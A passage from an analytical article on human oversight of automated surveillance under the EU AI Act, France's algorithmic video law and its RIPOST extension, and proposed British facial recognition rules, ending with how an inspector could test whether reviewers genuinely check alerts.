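A developer could meet much of this requirement by adding a few buttons, but these won't help a reviewer whose manager complains about every override. Article 26 also requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Specialists quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* likewise say that oversight depends on training and authority.

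*The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Article 14 neither acknowledges nor seriously addresses the basic problem that people trust accurate systems more and so notice their failures less. It is too harsh to say that Article 14 doesn't acknowledge the problem, since it mentions automation bias by name and says that overseers must be able to remain aware of it. But awareness may not help much, since most participants in the Merced experiment gave way to the robots despite being warned that the robots might be wrong.

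The strictest oversight rule covers remote biometric identification, such as comparing faces in a crowd with a watchlist. An organisation may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. *Article 14* allows an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where the requirement is disproportionate under European or national law. A shopping centre would therefore need two people to check a match, if data protection law allowed it to match faces. A police force might need only one, which is odd because the police can do more to someone they have misidentified.

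The two-person rule exists because of the serious consequences of a wrong match, according to the Act's explanation, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces. The two people can come from different organisations, and one of them can be the person operating the system. Two employees work the evening shift in the shopping centre, so each match would occupy both of them unless somebody elsewhere helped.

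The word "separately" is useful because a second reviewer who knows the first one's verdict adds less. The Act also requires the system to log who verified each match, but not why they agreed, and it sets no minimum time for the check.

Article 86 is the closest the Act comes to requiring reasons. It gives people significantly affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. An organisation would find it hard to explain a decision months later without some record of why the reviewer made it.

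### France's limits on algorithmic video

The French law of 2023 on algorithmic video surveillance, published in the Journal officiel, restricts what software may tell a reviewer. It may look only for types of event fixed in advance by decree. The original decree listed eight:

- abandoned objects
- the presence or use of weapons
- people or vehicles going against the normal direction of traffic
- people or vehicles in a forbidden or sensitive area
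- somebody on the ground after a fall
- crowd movements
- overcrowding
- fires

Most items on the list are things a camera can show. None is a judgement about what somebody intends, and the list doesn't include lingering at a shop door.

The software may only report that one of these events has occurred. It may not process biometric data or link automatically to other systems that hold personal data, so it lacks much of the context needed to judge intent. The law leaves people to find that context, and the software's alerts cannot by themselves justify a decision about an individual or a prosecution.

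The software must also remain permanently under the control of the people who use it. On its own, this phrase requires little more than their presence, but other provisions require more. The decree must set the conditions for training and authorising staff who see the alerts. The system must log every alert automatically, and the organisation must keep a register of what followed each one and who had access. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, can inspect all this.

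French lawmakers first set the trial of algorithmic video to end in March 2025, then extended it to the end of 2027. A public-order law known as RIPOST has now extended it again. The version agreed by a joint committee of both houses, printed in the Assemblée nationale's *2e séance du 21 juillet 2026* (2026), sets the end date at 31 December 2030. The Constitutional Council ruled on the law in August, and La Gazette France's *Sécurité du quotidien* doesn't list the algorithmic video provision among the seven that the Council struck down.

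The extension went ahead despite the trial's patchy results. Green and left-wing members of the Assemblée nationale who wanted to keep the 2027 date argued that no evaluation had convincingly shown that the technology worked.

The new version also allows the software in more places. Before, the authorities could use it only around sporting, recreational and cultural events at particular risk of terrorism or serious violence, including on nearby transport. They can now also use it at public buildings and places that face such risks permanently or in exceptional circumstances, once the interior minister has listed them. *France : le Conseil constitutionnel valide l’essentiel du projet de loi RIPOST* (Başhoruz, 2026) reports that the transport minister named the Gare du Nord in Paris, airports and the main station in Marseille as possible sites. He described the software as detecting "abnormal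 situations", which is much looser than the law's list of predetermined events.

La Quadrature du Net, which campaigns against the technology, warns in *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026) that three-month authorisations could be renewed indefinitely. The three-month limit applies to places at risk because of exceptional circumstances. In the joint committee's version, an authorisation for a place at permanent risk lasts as long as the permission for the cameras. The committee did not change the bar on decisions based on alerts alone.

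Private shops are outside the scheme. La Quadrature says the joint committee dropped an amendment to legalise software that analyses customers' movements in supermarkets. It adds that the CNIL and France's highest administrative court have found such software illegal, but that shops still install it.

### British rules on live facial recognition

British police use three kinds of facial recognition, according to Neighbourhood Watch's *Government launches consultation facial recognition technology*. Retrospective systems search for a face from an existing image, operator-initiated systems let an officer check a particular person, and live systems compare passers-by with a watchlist. Big Brother Watch, a privacy campaign group, complains in its *BBW Response to Home Office Consultation on Police Use of FRT* (2026) that their use has spread without any specific legislation.

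The police rely on their general powers to use live systems, within limits set by human rights, equality and data protection law. Under national police guidance, an officer decides whether to approach somebody.

In the leading case, the Court of Appeal ruled in 2020 that a pilot by South Wales Police was unlawful, partly because officers had too much freedom to decide whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. The force had also not done enough to find out whether its software was biased by race or sex.

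As one safeguard against bias, the force had people, including at least one police officer, check any match before anyone acted on it. The court considered this check important but not a substitute for investigating the software, and noted that people also make mistakes when identifying faces. This reasoning is close to Green's argument, and it had legal consequences in this case.

The government proposes to replace this patchwork. The Home Office ran its *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025) from 4 December 2025 to 12 February 2026 and promised to respond within 12 weeks. According to its *Options assessment*, the consultation will lead to legislation, supported by guidance. The new framework might also cover object recognition and "inferential" tools, which draw conclusions about people from how they look or behave. Software said to judge intent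 could count as inferential.

In *Commissioner's response to the live facial recognition consultation*, Webster (2026), the commissioner for biometrics and surveillance cameras, calls for a meaningful regulatory regime that puts principles such as necessity into practice. In its *Submission to Home Office consultation on a new legal framework*, the civil liberties group Statewatch advises against copying the AI Act, whose safeguards it considers vague or easy to get round. The police exception to the two-person rule lends some support to that view.

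The proposals would cover only law enforcement. Page argues in *Two cameras, two rules* for consistent standards for police and private users of live facial recognition in public spaces. Under the government's narrower approach, a British shopping centre that matched customers' faces would remain subject to general laws such as data protection, even if new rules applied to the police camera outside.

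### What an inspector could check

The table compares what the European and French rules demand. Britain has no comparable statute yet.

| Rule | Presence | Competence | Time | Power to overrule | Record of reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU exception for supporting a human assessment of a crime, in force | Yes | Not specified | Not specified | Implied | Not specified, but the facts must be verifiable |
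| EU oversight of high-risk systems, from December 2027 | Yes | Yes | Not specified | Yes | Only indirectly, through the right to an explanation |
| EU checks on face matches, from December 2027 | Two people, with exceptions | Yes | Not specified | Yes | The reviewers' names, not their reasons |
| French algorithmic video, until the end of 2030 | Yes | Training set by decree | Not specified | Implied | What followed each alert, not why |

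An inspector can easily check presence from staff rosters and login records. Certificates show only that somebody attended a course, so results on planted test clips would be better evidence of competence.

None of these rules sets a minimum review time, although time is one of the easiest things to check. The software can record when a reviewer opens and closes each alert. If a reviewer at the invented site closed all 592 daily alerts in half an hour, the log would show an average of three seconds for each. A longer time is less informative, because the reviewer may have left a clip open without watching it.

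An inspector checking whether reviewers can overrule the software would need to look at how often they do so, as well as whether the system allows it. Nearly all the alerts at the invented site are false, so a reviewer who confirmed half of them would be deferring to the software too much. The inspector could also ask what happened to reviewers who dismissed an alert and turned out to be wrong. If the organisation disciplined them but said nothing to those who confirmed false alerts, few reviewers would feel free to overrule the software.

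A record of reasons would be the best evidence of whether a reviewer had only signed off. An inspector could read 50 closed alerts and check whether each reason mentions a fact about the case, such as what the guard learned by speaking to the man, or just repeats the software's label. The inspector should also compare the reasons with any text the software drafted, since reviewers may have copied it. In the university security centre described earlier, analysts reused their assistant's output in more than 90% of the cases where they consulted it. Even a reason the reviewer wrote unaided may be a justification they thought of after deciding.

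If writing a reason took half a minute, writing one for every alert at the invented site would add about five hours of work a day. Requiring reasons only for the 42 or so alerts that a reviewer confirms would cut this to about 20 minutes and still cover everyone staff then approach. But dismissals would go unexplained, and the disputed decision in the Tumbler Ridge case was a decision not to call the police.
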